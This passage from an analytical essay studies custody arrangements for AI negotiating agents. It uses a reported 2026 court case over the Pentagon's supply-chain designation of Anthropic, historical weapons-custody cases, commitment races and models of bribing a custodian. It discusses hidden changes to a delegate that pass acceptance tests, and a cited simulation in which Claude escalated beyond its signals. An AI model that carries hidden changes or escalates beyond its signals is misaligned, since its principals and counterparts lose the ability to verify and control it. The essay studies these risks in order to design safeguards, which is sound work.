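The designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition includes the word "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that much of the ruling depended on that word. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it,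 so neither word required a bad motive. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Henderson dissented. Because the same definition also lists "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Henderson concluded that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion by deception. In Henderson's view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Henderson also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

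The majority held only that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion, and said judges owe more deference on national security questions. It did not find that Anthropic had planted anything in Claude or was likely to. It also said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
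| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Access to the running model | Anthropic had none | Not decisive, because Anthropic shapes each new version |
| Milder measures | The department showed no sign of having considered any | The Secretary could make "a clean break" and avoid a long inquiry |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
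| Result | Set aside | Upheld, 2–1 |

Henderson reads the 2018 law, and the California court reads section 3252, as covering something close to quiet retuning. A custodian can help with that by checking files and running tests. The majority's reading also covers limits that a supplier openly announces and builds into its product. Custody offers no remedy for those limits, because the custodian would be keeping them in place.

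On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California decision. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The second designation remains in force.

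### How the roles differed from those in custody

The Pentagon dispute differs from a custody agreement, in which the counterpart fears that the principal will change the delegate. The Pentagon was using Claude for its own work and feared the model's supplier, and no counterpart was relying on Claude to keep a promise.

The host wasn't neutral either. The department controlled its own networks and had the final say on each version. Cloud companies took part in the testing, but no third party held the models under an agreement with both sides. (Whether such companies could serve as custodians is a separate question.)

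As a result, the department could keep Anthropic away from the running model, but Anthropic had no way to check whether the department was respecting the two limits. A neutral custodian could have protected both sides, for example by confirming that the department's prompts stayed within the limits without showing them to Anthropic.

Even so, a custodian probably wouldn't have ended the dispute, because the department objected to the limits themselves. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026) defends that position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty would remain even if everyone agreed that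 the supplier could not change the model.

The negotiations show how a contract can create such uncertainty. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. The California court described this as an offer to allow exceptions, but Michael saw it as a demand for an approval role in operations. A custody agreement could avoid this problem by letting the custodian decide on exceptions under criteria both sides had accepted beforehand.

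The case also tested only part of what a custodian would have to protect. Anthropic's role ended once it had supplied the model, so the parties argued about the weights and how the company had trained them. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether hosting would reassure a counterpart who feared a change to the delegate's instructions.

### Distrust of the next version

Custody of the current version of Claude did not resolve the department's distrust of the next one. This problem is more serious for a counterpart the longer it needs the delegate. Suppose the seller from the earlier examples replaces its delegate every six months, and each sale takes ten days from payment to shipment. A sale that begins on a random day then has about a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the next replacement. If the custodian also lets the old version finish any sale it has started, the buyer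 never has to trust the new one.

A customer who relies on the seller's two-year promise of equal treatment has no such escape. The seller will replace the delegate three times in that time. If each new version has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a hidden change that passes the tests, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Stricter tests would lower that chance.

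The customer could have a veto over new versions, much like the department's power to decide what ran on its networks. The veto is useful only while the old version is still good enough. The department could safely have rejected one suspicious version of Claude, but if it had kept refusing, it would eventually have been left with an outdated model, which is the problem the majority described in its phrase about amber.

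The department needed better models for its own work, but a buyer may be happy for the seller's delegate to stay outdated. The delegate doesn't need the latest model to ship goods after payment, and if it also bargains over the price, an outdated model may get the buyer a better deal, as the weaker model did in Anthropic's *Project Deal*. An outdated delegate therefore mainly disadvantages the seller, so most of the pressure to update will come from the seller.

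The department dealt with its distrust by changing suppliers. That might help if the concern is one company's motives, but a new supplier's model would be just as hard to inspect. Changing a delegate's supplier would also mean new weights, so the custodian would have to repeat every acceptance test, and the counterpart would have to decide whether it trusted the new developer more than the old one.

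The two sides could instead agree at the outset what happens if the counterpart rejects a new version. For example, the old version might keep running for another six months, after which either side could end the agreement. The seller would then know the longest it could be stuck with an outdated delegate, and the customer would know how long it had to find another supplier.

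## Taking the agent back, by agreement or by force

A right to end a custody agreement resolves little unless the agreement also specifies what happens to the delegate and to the promises it hasn't yet kept. Custody can end when the agreement expires, both sides agree to end it, one side gives notice or breaks the terms, or the principal takes the delegate back without permission.

### Endings that the agreement can plan for

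Expiry is the easiest to plan for. If the seller's delegate ships within ten days of payment, a buyer can safely pay until ten days before the expiry date. The custodian could also keep the delegate running past that date, taking no new orders, until it has shipped every paid one.

A known last day does much more harm to a deal that depends on reputation than to one carried out by a delegate in custody. A seller who ships only to win the next order has no reason to ship the last one, so the buyer won't pay for it. The seller then has nothing to gain by shipping the second-to-last order, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier order, back to the first. This doesn't happen with a delegate in custody, because it ships the last order on the same instructions as the first.

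The principal can withdraw the delegate by agreement only if everyone to whom the delegate still owes something consents. If a seller's only promise is to ship orders, it can stop taking new ones for ten days, after which no obligations remain and no one's consent is needed. But a customer who was promised equal treatment for two years can refuse or ask for payment in return for consent.

Notice works for withdrawal much as it does for updates, but the agreement must specify what happens if the principal cancels the notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal in January 2003, it argued that only the one remaining day had to pass. A seller could do the same by cancelling a ten-day notice on the ninth day, then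 withdrawing a year later with one day's warning. The agreement should therefore require a new, full notice period after any cancellation.

A breach by the seller, such as feeding the delegate false stock figures, shouldn't end custody automatically, because a seller could then leave by breaching on purpose. But if the buyer reverses its payment, the seller should no longer have to ship. Often the custodian won't know who is right, and an arbitrator may take months to decide. In the meantime, the delegate could finish the orders that nobody disputes and take no new ones, while the custodian holds any disputed money.

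### Warning time

Guards, encryption and machines in another country can prevent the principal from taking the delegate back without permission. Alarms, seals and inspections can only reveal the withdrawal, so their value depends on the warning time, which is the time between the counterpart discovering the withdrawal and the harm occurring.

Suppose the buyer's bank can cancel a payment for two days after the buyer sends it, and the seller pulls the delegate out of custody just after the payment leaves. An immediate alarm gives the buyer two days to cancel, which is plenty. A custodian that checks once a week, at a time the seller can't predict, has only a 2 in 7 chance of finding out before the payment becomes final. A later discovery gives the buyer evidence for a claim, but it comes too late to cancel the payment of 50.

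States and armed groups have put weapons into custody many times, and four cases show how differently it can end.

| Case | Who could open the store | What happened | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia, 1992–93 | The UN and the local Serb authority, with one lock each | Serb forces broke in after a Croatian attack | Days at most |
| Nepal, from 2007 | The Maoist camp commander | The weapons stayed in store until the peace process ended | An instant alarm, but armed fighters within minutes |
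| North Korea, 2002 | North Korea | It cut the inspectors' seals and expelled the inspectors | About six months before it had the plutonium |
| Iran, 2015 | Russia, which kept the uranium | Iran later enriched more | About a year, by an American estimate |

### Stores that the depositor could open

In 1992, UN peacekeepers took charge of protected areas in Croatia, where local Serbs had fought against Croatian rule. Serb forces there put tanks, artillery and mortars into storage. *Managing Arms in Peace Processes* (Ekwall-Uebelhart and Raevsky, 1996) describes a double-lock system, in which the UN controlled one lock on each store and local Serb officials controlled the other. Control was formally split, since opening a store required both parties, but the stores stood on territory that Serb forces controlled, and those forces could break the locks.

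On 22 January 1993 the Croatian army attacked one of the areas. Serb forces mobilised and took back the heavy weapons from about 200 depots. One chapter of the book places the mobilisation on the day of the attack, while another places the break-ins after Croatian troops captured a dam on 27 January. At least some break-ins happened earlier, because on 25 January the UN Security Council demanded the return of the seized weapons in *Security Council resolution 802 (1993)*. An April agreement to put the weapons back under UN supervision did little good, as the fighting continued.

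The Serb forces broke in because the other side had attacked and the custodian hadn't protected them, not because they had found a weak lock. In Sector West, another of the protected areas, the UN commander and his civilian colleague spent a tense night persuading Serb commanders that peacekeepers would defend them, and the weapons stayed in store. The persuasion clearly mattered, but it's hard to tell how much the locks contributed, because Raevsky says that the UN alone controlled the stores there, while Ekwall-Uebelhart describes double locks in that sector too.

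Leaving the weapons there was risky. In May 1995 Croatia attacked and captured Sector West. Raevsky had little doubt that, in a surprise attack, the Serb forces would have had no time to retrieve and deploy their heavy weapons. A principal that leaves its delegate in custody takes a similar risk. If the buyer can cheat in an hour and the custodian needs a month to release the seller from its promises, the seller has a reason to break the custody before the buyer cheats.

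The peacekeepers also learned that when a party denied inspectors entry to a weapons storage site, they could assume the party had removed weapons from it. There were 185 such sites by 1994, and later sightings often confirmed the assumption. A custodian that stores only a reference copy could likewise treat a refused check as a warning sign.

Nepal's arrangement did not try to prevent withdrawal. After a ten-year war, the Maoist rebels and the government signed the *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006). The rebels put their weapons into containers at seven main camps. The UN supplied a lock for each container, but the Maoist camp commander kept the key. A camera monitored the store day and night, a device on each door recorded every opening, and a siren would sound in the UN's office if anyone opened a door without switching off the alarm. The national army had to lock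 up an equal number of weapons on similar terms.

The fighters lived beside the containers and could have armed themselves within minutes. They also had up to 525 weapons outside the containers for guard duty. So the siren offered almost no protection against a sudden attack. But it did let each side see that the other hadn't started preparing for war, and both sides had political reasons to keep the peace. The Hindu reported that when the UN mission left in January 2011, the two sides set up a joint body to take over the monitoring. Later that year, according to ShareSansar's *Maoists agree to hand over keys to arms containers*, the Maoists agreed to give up the keys. The army took over the camps and the weapons in 2012.

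In Nepal's peace process, the Maoists kept the keys to their stored weapons, and a siren would alert UN monitors if anyone opened the containers without permission. This precedent is encouraging, but mainly for deals that both sides still want. In the sale, the seller wants to get out of the deal as soon as the buyer has paid, and a siren wouldn't stop the seller from taking the agent back.

North Korea gave far more warning. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it shut down its reactor at Yongbyon, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) placed seals and cameras there, including at a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods. A seal is a tag that reveals tampering, and anyone with cutters can remove it. On 12 December 2002, North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor and asked the IAEA to remove the seals. It began cutting them itself about ten days later,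 and the inspectors left on 31 December.

North Korea said it had extracted the plutonium from the rods by the middle of 2003, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. The seals had given immediate warning, and other governments had about six months before the plutonium was ready, but none of them found a response that stopped North Korea. A counterpart should therefore know how it would respond to a warning before it accepts custody that reveals withdrawal but can't prevent it.

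### Moving the asset out of reach

In December 2015, as part of its nuclear agreement with six world powers, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium. Iran had no right to get the shipment back and no means of seizing it. The American government estimated that, under the agreement as a whole, Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

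The shipment to Russia removed a stockpile but left Iran able to make another without taking anything back. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, according to an IAEA estimate in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

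A second shipment looks unlikely for now. Russia's offer to take the uranium was still open in February 2026 (AL-Monitor, *Russia says uranium proposal for Iran is still on the table*, 2026). A new war began at the end of that month. In March, President Trump reportedly rejected Russia's proposal (The New Arab, *Trump rejects Putin's proposal to move Iranian enriched uranium to Russia*, 2026). In May, with a ceasefire in place, Iran reportedly offered to send part of the stockpile to a third country (Bloomberg, *Iran Makes New Offer on Uranium in Response to US, WSJ Says*, 2026). By November, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council was saying that the country would not remove "a single atom".

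A June memorandum had given the two countries 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the deadline. In early December, Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) quoted Iran's foreign minister as saying that diplomacy was still possible, though Iran did not trust the United States.

A custodian would now also struggle to say what it was supposed to receive, because inspectors haven't been able to verify how much uranium survived the bombing. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported in November that the agency did not know the exact location of a site in Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material. A deposit would prove less the longer the two sides wait to agree on a custodian.

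### Why copies change the problem

Unlike a rifle locked in a container, a file in custody can also be on the principal's own computers. The seller probably kept a copy of its delegate's weights, or could train something similar, so it gains very little that it didn't already have when the custodian returns the files at the end of an agreement. It does regain the power to act without the custodian, such as control over the warehouse password.

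A seller that wants to back out of the deal after being paid doesn't need its files back either. It could simply switch off the delegate before the goods leave, as with the enclave described earlier.

The custodian can copy an agent, unlike uranium, and keep the second copy ready in another city or country in case someone shuts down the first. The two copies would need a shared record of orders, and each extra copy gives a thief another target. A backup also doesn't help if the seller seizes the warehouse instead of shutting down the agent.

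Destroying a copy proves even less than returning one. The custodian can wipe a disk in front of witnesses, but it can't show that no other copy exists. An auditor can check that the custodian still has a file by asking about random blocks of it, as described earlier, but has no similar way to check that the custodian has kept no copy. Encryption helps a little, because if the only key to the stored files is inside a device, crushing the device makes the encrypted copies useless. But the custodian's machines had to decrypt the weights to run the delegate, and somebody may have copied them then.

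Deleting an agent is therefore not enough to back a promise never to use it again. The counterpart would also need a way to watch for other copies. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that, for the most capable AI systems, this might mean monitoring large data centres across a country. Even that wouldn't work for a small negotiating agent, which might run on a single machine.

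### Holding something the principal would miss

The custodian might also hold a deposit that the principal can't copy, since a principal loses little when it abandons one copy of a delegate. Patell and Guest include a similar deposit among their proposals for how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. The United States would place money, other assets or computing power with an independent third party and forfeit them if it broke the promise.

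They think a deposit would work better than money spent to show good intentions. An aggressive government would be willing to spend the money too, because rivals would then leave it alone until it was strong enough to attack. By then the money would be gone whether or not it attacked, so the spending would not affect its decision. With a deposit, the government would still have something to lose.

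Patell and Guest see three difficulties:

- **When to return the deposit.** If the date is fixed, the United States could wait for it and attack the next day. They suggest using AI chips that sit in a foreign country indefinitely. The United States could use the chips remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them. Another option is to return the deposit a considerable time after American AI reaches an agreed level, which would give rivals a limited period of safety in which to negotiate or catch up.
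- **How much to hold.** A deposit large enough to deter an attack may be too large for any government to approve. It may also lose its force. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 5 per cent of yearly output would shrink to 0.5 per cent. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as historical artefacts.
- **Seizure by the depositor.** A country strong enough to crush its rivals could probably take the deposit back by force. The third party might destroy it on the first sign of an attack, so that the United States would have to strike the rival and the third party at the same moment.

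Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept it today. The deposit they propose serves as a hostage and is separate from the AI system whose conduct worries the rivals, so it would supplement custody of a delegate, not replace it.

An ordinary sale avoids some of these difficulties because the custodian can simply return the seller's deposit when the goods arrive. How large the deposit must be depends on how likely the seller is to lose it by escaping the deal. Suppose the seller gains 30 by escaping, the custodian has an 80 per cent chance of declaring the deposit forfeit, and the seller then has a 25 per cent chance of getting it back anyway. The probability of losing the deposit is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, so any deposit above 50 deters the seller. If the seller were powerful enough to have a 90 per cent chance of getting it back, the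 deposit would have to exceed 375. Courts usually keep that chance low between firms, but between states only distance and the custodian's own defences may do so.

### A delegate that nobody can recall

In the cases so far, stronger custody has been better for the counterpart. It can also be worse, because a delegate that the principal can't recall will carry out a threat as reliably as it keeps a promise.

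Take a seller with an item that is worth 100 to a buyer and nothing to the seller if it stays unsold. The buyer makes a single offer in whole numbers. If the seller answered in person, it would accept 1, since 1 is better than nothing. Now suppose the seller has placed a delegate in custody that refuses any offer below 60. An offer of 60 leaves the buyer with 40. An offer of 1 succeeds only if the seller manages to retune or recall the delegate in time, which it will certainly try to do. If the chance of that is q, the low offer earns the buyer 99q on average. Other offers below 60 face the same refusal and cost more, so the buyer offers 60 and not 1 when

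40 ≥ 99q, that is, when q is at most about 0.40.

The same q decides how much a buyer will pay in advance for goods worth 80, as in the earlier sale.

| Chance q that the seller can change the delegate | Highest advance price for goods worth 80 | Highest minimum price the buyer will meet for the item worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 48 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 76 | 95 |

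Every improvement in custody that makes a promise more believable does the same for the seller's threat to refuse a lower price, so the seller can demand more. The promise makes possible a sale that benefits both sides, whereas the threat moves money from the buyer to the seller. If the seller overestimates what the buyer will pay, the threat prevents the sale. A buyer who values the item at 50 will refuse a price of 60, even though a sale at 30 would have benefited both sides.

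Hammond and colleagues warn that the ability to make credible commitments may increase extortion. One of their examples is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Victims are more likely to pay if the criminals can credibly promise to restore the files. A custodian could make that promise credible, so it can't avoid helping extortion just by accepting promises and rejecting threats.

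A further risk is that the principal can't predict everything a freely negotiating delegate will do, even when its files are fixed. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which language models played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Anthropic's Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of its games. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels they went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. Nothing was at stake in these games, but a government that had given up the power to recall such a delegate could end up in a conflict it hadn't meant to start.

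### Races to commit first

The buyer can do the same. If its delegate is fixed to pay no more than 40 before the seller commits, the seller does best to accept 40. So each side wants to commit first and make sure the other sees it. Hammond and colleagues call this a commitment race, a term they take from Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 writing. They add that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand those commitments to AI agents.

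A seller that commits today has to guess what the item is worth to the buyer, and may guess wrong. If it spends a week finding out, the buyer may commit first.

Both sides may also commit before either sees what the other has done. Suppose they have 100 to divide. If both stay flexible, each gets 50. If only one commits to taking 60, the other settles for 40. If both commit, there is no deal. In the equilibrium where both sides use the same strategy, each commits 20 per cent of the time, talks collapse 4 per cent of the time, and each side earns 48 on average. If they can commit to taking 90 instead, each does so 80 per cent of the time, talks collapse 64 per cent of the time, and each side earns 18 on average. Custody strong enough to support a demand for 90 therefore leaves both sides much worse off than no custody.

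With more than two sides, the order in which they commit can matter in less obvious ways. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) includes a game in which one player threatens another and a third could help the victim. The third player's help can cancel the threat if that player commits first, but if it commits last, the victim can no longer count on the help and the threat stands. A custodian that records who committed when would settle arguments about the order, but it would also make the advantage of committing first clearer.

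A custodian could remove the advantage of committing first by collecting commitments from both sides for a week and opening them together. If they conflict, it returns both, and neither takes effect. In the example, each side would demand 90, the custodian would return both demands, and the sides would then bargain through flexible delegates and get 50 each. This works only if both sides use the same custodian, or custodians that share a register. Otherwise one side could commit elsewhere on the first day.

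### Expiry dates and refusals

An expiry date weakens a threat if the other side can wait. Suppose the seller's minimum of 60 lapses after 30 days, after which the buyer can offer 1. Waiting saves the buyer 59, so it will wait if the delay costs less than about 2 a day. The promise to ship needs only ten days of custody after payment, so a short expiry date can weaken the threat without undermining that promise. A short expiry date doesn't help if the buyer needs the item tomorrow or the promise has to last two years. It also doesn't help if the seller can renew the term alone, because the seller can then keep the threat in place indefinitely.

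The custodian could also refuse to hold some commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unilateral commitment devices, which one party can use alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several. If a custodian accepts only terms that the counterpart has signed, a seller can't deposit a threat on its own and announce it. But the buyer may accept a bad term to get a good one, such as when a delegate ships reliably but also refuses to go below 60. Two firms could also agree on a threat against a third that hasn't signed.

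Banning every threat would go too far, because some commitments to punish support cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither cheated. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that a commitment to cooperate if the other side does is enough to solve this problem, while an unconditional commitment is not. The conditional commitment includes a threat to cheat if the other side cheats. In other games, a player gains by giving up its threats. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that ruling out some threats can induce others to cooperate, so a principal might willingly deposit with the custodian a delegate that can't make those threats.

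The custodian would find it difficult to judge each threat. A minimum price of 60 might be extortion, or it might be what the item cost the seller. A simpler rule would depend on when the principal wants its delegate back. The seller could recall the delegate freely before the buyer paid. The custodian would hold the buyer's 50 until the goods shipped, and after payment the seller could recall the delegate only if the custodian returned the money.

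Under this rule the threat fails, because the buyer knows that a seller facing an offer of 1 can recall the delegate and accept. The promise to ship holds, because a seller who recalls the delegate after payment keeps goods that cost 30 but gives up the 50. A flat fee for recall would instead make the threat to refuse more credible. If recall cost 35, no seller would pay that to accept an offer of 1.

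Returning the money isn't enough if the buyer has spent more than the price in reliance on the delegate, for instance by building a factory around a two-year supply promise. The seller would then have to leave a larger sum with the custodian. The rule also isn't neutral. In the example it leaves the seller with 1 and the buyer with 99, because the buyer makes the only offer. A seller that dislikes this can look for a custodian willing to hold its threat, and may be willing to pay more for one.

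## Whether the custodian can be bribed, and how to keep it honest

A custodian that can stop the seller from retuning its delegate can also be bribed to allow it. In the earlier sale, a seller that has received the buyer's 50 saves 30 by not shipping the goods. It could pay the custodian 20 to load a delegate that doesn't ship and still gain 10. Custody would then leave the buyer relying on the custodian's honesty instead of the seller's.

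A bribe to the custodian is a side contract, a secret agreement that undoes or alters the public one. In a renegotiation, everyone who signed the public agreement consents openly to the change. Suppose the seller's cost of supply jumps from 30 to 90 after the buyer has paid. The goods are worth only 80 to the buyer, so both sides gain if the seller pays the buyer 85 to cancel. The custodian should allow this, because the buyer needs protection only from changes it hasn't agreed to.

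Open renegotiation can still weaken an agreement. People who expect to soften a penalty later have less reason to fear it now.

### Contracts that two parties can rewrite

Much of the theory is about contracts that one player signs with an outsider to influence a rival who hasn't signed. The player and the outsider can lawfully cancel such a contract whenever they like. A custody agreement also includes the buyer, so the seller and custodian would breach it if they changed it without the buyer. But a secret change would still stop the shipment, so the theory is a guide to side contracts between those two.

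As the first section explained, a contract of this kind commits nobody if its two parties can easily replace it. In 1988 the economist Mathias Dewatripont described one thing that can make replacing it harder, in a model that Gerratana and Koçkesen summarise. A firm signs a contract with a labour union to deter a rival from entering its market. If the rival enters anyway, the union can propose new terms, but by then the firm knows something about its own position that the union doesn't. This makes agreement harder, so the original contract can still deter the rival.

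A seller and a custodian might fail to agree on a bribe because the custodian doesn't know how much the seller would save by not shipping. Suppose the custodian thinks the saving is equally likely to be 30 or 100. Demanding 30 would earn it a certain 30, but demanding 100 would earn it 50 on average, so it demands 100. A seller who would save only 30 refuses and ships the goods. A seller who would save 100 can pay, so the buyer is least safe in the deals where it has the most to lose.

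Gerratana and Koçkesen study a different problem, in which the outsider can't see what the rival did. In their bargaining example, the rival makes the responder either a low offer, worth 1 to the responder, or a high offer, worth 3. The responder has agreed to pay the outsider 1 more if it accepts an offer than if it refuses. It therefore gains nothing by accepting a low offer, so it can credibly refuse one, and the rival makes the high offer.

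If a low offer arrived, the responder and the outsider would together gain 1 by changing the contract so that the responder accepted. But the outsider sees only whether the responder accepts, not which offer it received. It suspects that the offer was high, in which case the original contract would give it full payment, so it won't take less. Gerratana and Koçkesen also give a game in which the outsider's ignorance doesn't help and the commitment fails.

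An AI custodian usually knows a lot about the deal. If it hosts the delegate, it logs the buyer's payment and knows what the seller wants and when. Withholding this information would make bribery harder to arrange, but it would also prevent the custodian from doing its job.

### A third party that may be corrupt

*Contracting with Third Parties*, a 2009 paper by Baliga and Sjöström, offers a more hopeful result. An architect and a builder each know how well the other worked, but a court can't tell. Under their contract, both submit reports, which determine their payments. If the reports differ, at least one of them is lying, and the contract has to punish both.

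With only two parties, punishing them would mean destroying something valuable, such as the building, so they would agree to skip the punishment. If they pay fines to a third party instead, nothing is lost, so they have nothing to gain by renegotiating.

The third party might conspire with the builder, who would lie on purpose in return for a share of the fines. Baliga and Sjöström propose holding the hearing in private and making the public order the same whatever the two parties reported. The builder then can't prove to outsiders that it told the agreed lie, and the third party can keep the money and deny that there were any fines. They prove that for every possible side contract, play can continue in a way that leaves one of the conspirators worse off, which is enough to support an equilibrium in which nobody signs one.

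The result depends on a condition called symmetry, which means that all the parties together can use any kind of contract that a colluding pair can. For example, if the pair can meet in private, the original hearing can be private too.

This assumption is reasonable for AI custody, but it would also help a seller bribe a corrupt custodian when neither trusts the other. They could place the bribe with a second custodian, whose own delegate would release it once the first custodian had loaded the retuned files.

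In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the third party only receives money. An incorruptible judge, which they say could be a computer program, hears the reports and orders the trade. A custodian that runs the delegate decides whether the goods ship, so it has the judge's job rather than the third party's. Their proof therefore covers a corruptible firm that holds the deposits, but not one that hosts the delegate. To apply the proof, the two sides would need hardware or software that did the judge's work and that the custodian's staff could not alter.

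Bull (2009), in *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side Contracting in Team Production*, replied that conspirators can often do better than Baliga and Sjöström allow. In Bull's setting, team members share what they produce and pay fines to a third party if output falls short. One member can agree with the third party to slack off and split the fines. If their side contract can depend on what they say at the original hearing, it can impose a huge penalty on whichever of them departs from what they agreed to say. The two then act as one person, and Bull proves that adding the third party achieves nothing.

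The same holds if the hearing is private but the side contract can depend on the payments ordered at the hearing. Bull calls this a reasonable middle ground, since court decisions are usually public.

Bull's assumption fits the sale more closely, because the seller can see whether the goods left its own warehouse and pay the bribe afterwards, without a transcript of what the custodian did. Secrecy gives more protection where results are ambiguous. For example, if the delegate has promised to treat two customers equally, a seller that paid the custodian to have one of them favoured might be unable to tell whether the custodian had done it.

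Baliga and Sjöström also consider a team, for which they add a whistle-blowing clause. The third party can secretly report a conspiracy, and the judge then punishes the other conspirator without revealing who reported it. Bull points out that the third party earns the same whichever team member it names, so the scheme relies on it naming the right one without any incentive to do so.

A custody agreement could require the seller to leave a deposit, which the seller loses if the custodian reports an attempted bribe. If the custodian has a one-in-three chance of reporting, a deposit above 60 deters a seller who would gain 30 from a successful bribe, however small the bribe. The custodian shouldn't receive the forfeited deposit, because it could then profit by reporting bribes that nobody offered.

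### A private coin toss

*Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2024) deals with open renegotiation. An employer pays a worker by results so that the worker will try hard. Once the work is done but before the results are known, the uncertain pay can no longer affect effort, and both would prefer a fixed wage. A worker who expects the employer to offer one has less reason to try. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1990 that the worker therefore sometimes slacks in equilibrium.

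Attar and colleagues change one detail. Under the original contract, the worker now privately learns the result of a coin toss before answering the employer's new offer. The result affects how much the worker would get by keeping the original contract, so the employer doesn't know how much it has to offer. An offer that used to be profitable no longer is, because the worker is too likely to refuse it. They prove that the only equilibrium is the one the employer and worker would reach if renegotiation were impossible.

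A custodian could easily toss a coin and keep the result secret. But the model is about a paid worker who dislikes risk, and a delegate isn't paid. It also assumes that nobody can corrupt whatever tosses the coin, so it can't show that a custodian will be honest. Custody can still borrow the idea that a little deliberate uncertainty can make a deal fall through, which applies to bribes as well as wages.

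### What the custodian stands to lose

In these models, a custodian has little reason to refuse a plain cash offer, but its future income might give it one. In a 1990 paper on medieval trade, Milgrom, North and Weingast modelled a private judge who kept records of merchants' unpaid debts from earlier disputes. Merchants paid the judge to look up a trading partner before a deal, and refused to trade honestly with anyone with a bad record.

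They then asked what would keep the judge honest, and analyzed extortion, in which the judge threatens to report a bad record for a merchant with a clean one unless the merchant pays. In their equilibrium, a merchant who pays once will face the same demand at every later deal, so merchants refuse and stay away, and the judge loses a fee and gains nothing from the threat.

A custodian could similarly threaten to report falsely that an honest seller's delegate has been retuned. Refusing the custodian's demands is harder for the seller than for the merchant, because the custodian already holds the seller's delegate and the seller may have paid orders still open. Published fingerprints would help, since an outside auditor could use them to check the accusation.

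Milgrom and colleagues thought the hardest bribes to prevent would be those from merchants who wanted to hide a bad record, and they did not solve that case. It is the case that matters most for custody, because a seller with a retuned delegate would want the same thing. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) find that economic history does not support the view that private judges successfully replaced public authorities, at the Champagne fairs or elsewhere. The model shows how a judge's reputation could work, but it does not show that reputation was ever enough without a state.

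The same reasoning gives a simple condition for bribes. Suppose the custodian earns a fee f on each deal and has posted a bond B, a sum it forfeits if someone proves that it cheated. Let δ be the discount factor, the present value of 1 that the custodian expects to earn on the next deal, which is below 1 partly because there may not be a next deal. All its future fees are then worth δf/(1 − δ) today. If it accepts a bribe b, it loses the bond and those fees with probability p, the chance of detection. It therefore refuses when

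b ≤ p(B + δf/(1 − δ)).

Suppose the fee is 4 per period, the discount factor is 0.95 and the detection probability is 0.5. The future fees are worth 0.95 × 4/0.05, or 76. A custodian that takes a bribe has a 0.5 chance of losing them, so it refuses bribes up to 38 even without a bond. The seller can't profitably offer more than the 30 it saves, so the buyer is safe.

If one deal is a hundred times larger, the seller can offer up to 3,000, while the custodian's future is still worth 76. The bond then has to be 3,000/0.5 − 76, or 5,924.

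| Situation | p | δ | Bond needed against a bribe of 30 | Bond needed against a bribe of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | 0.95 | None | 5,924 |
| Good detection | 0.9 | 0.95 | None | 3,257 |
| Poor detection | 0.1 | 0.95 | 224 | 29,924 |
| Custodian about to close | 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 6,000 |

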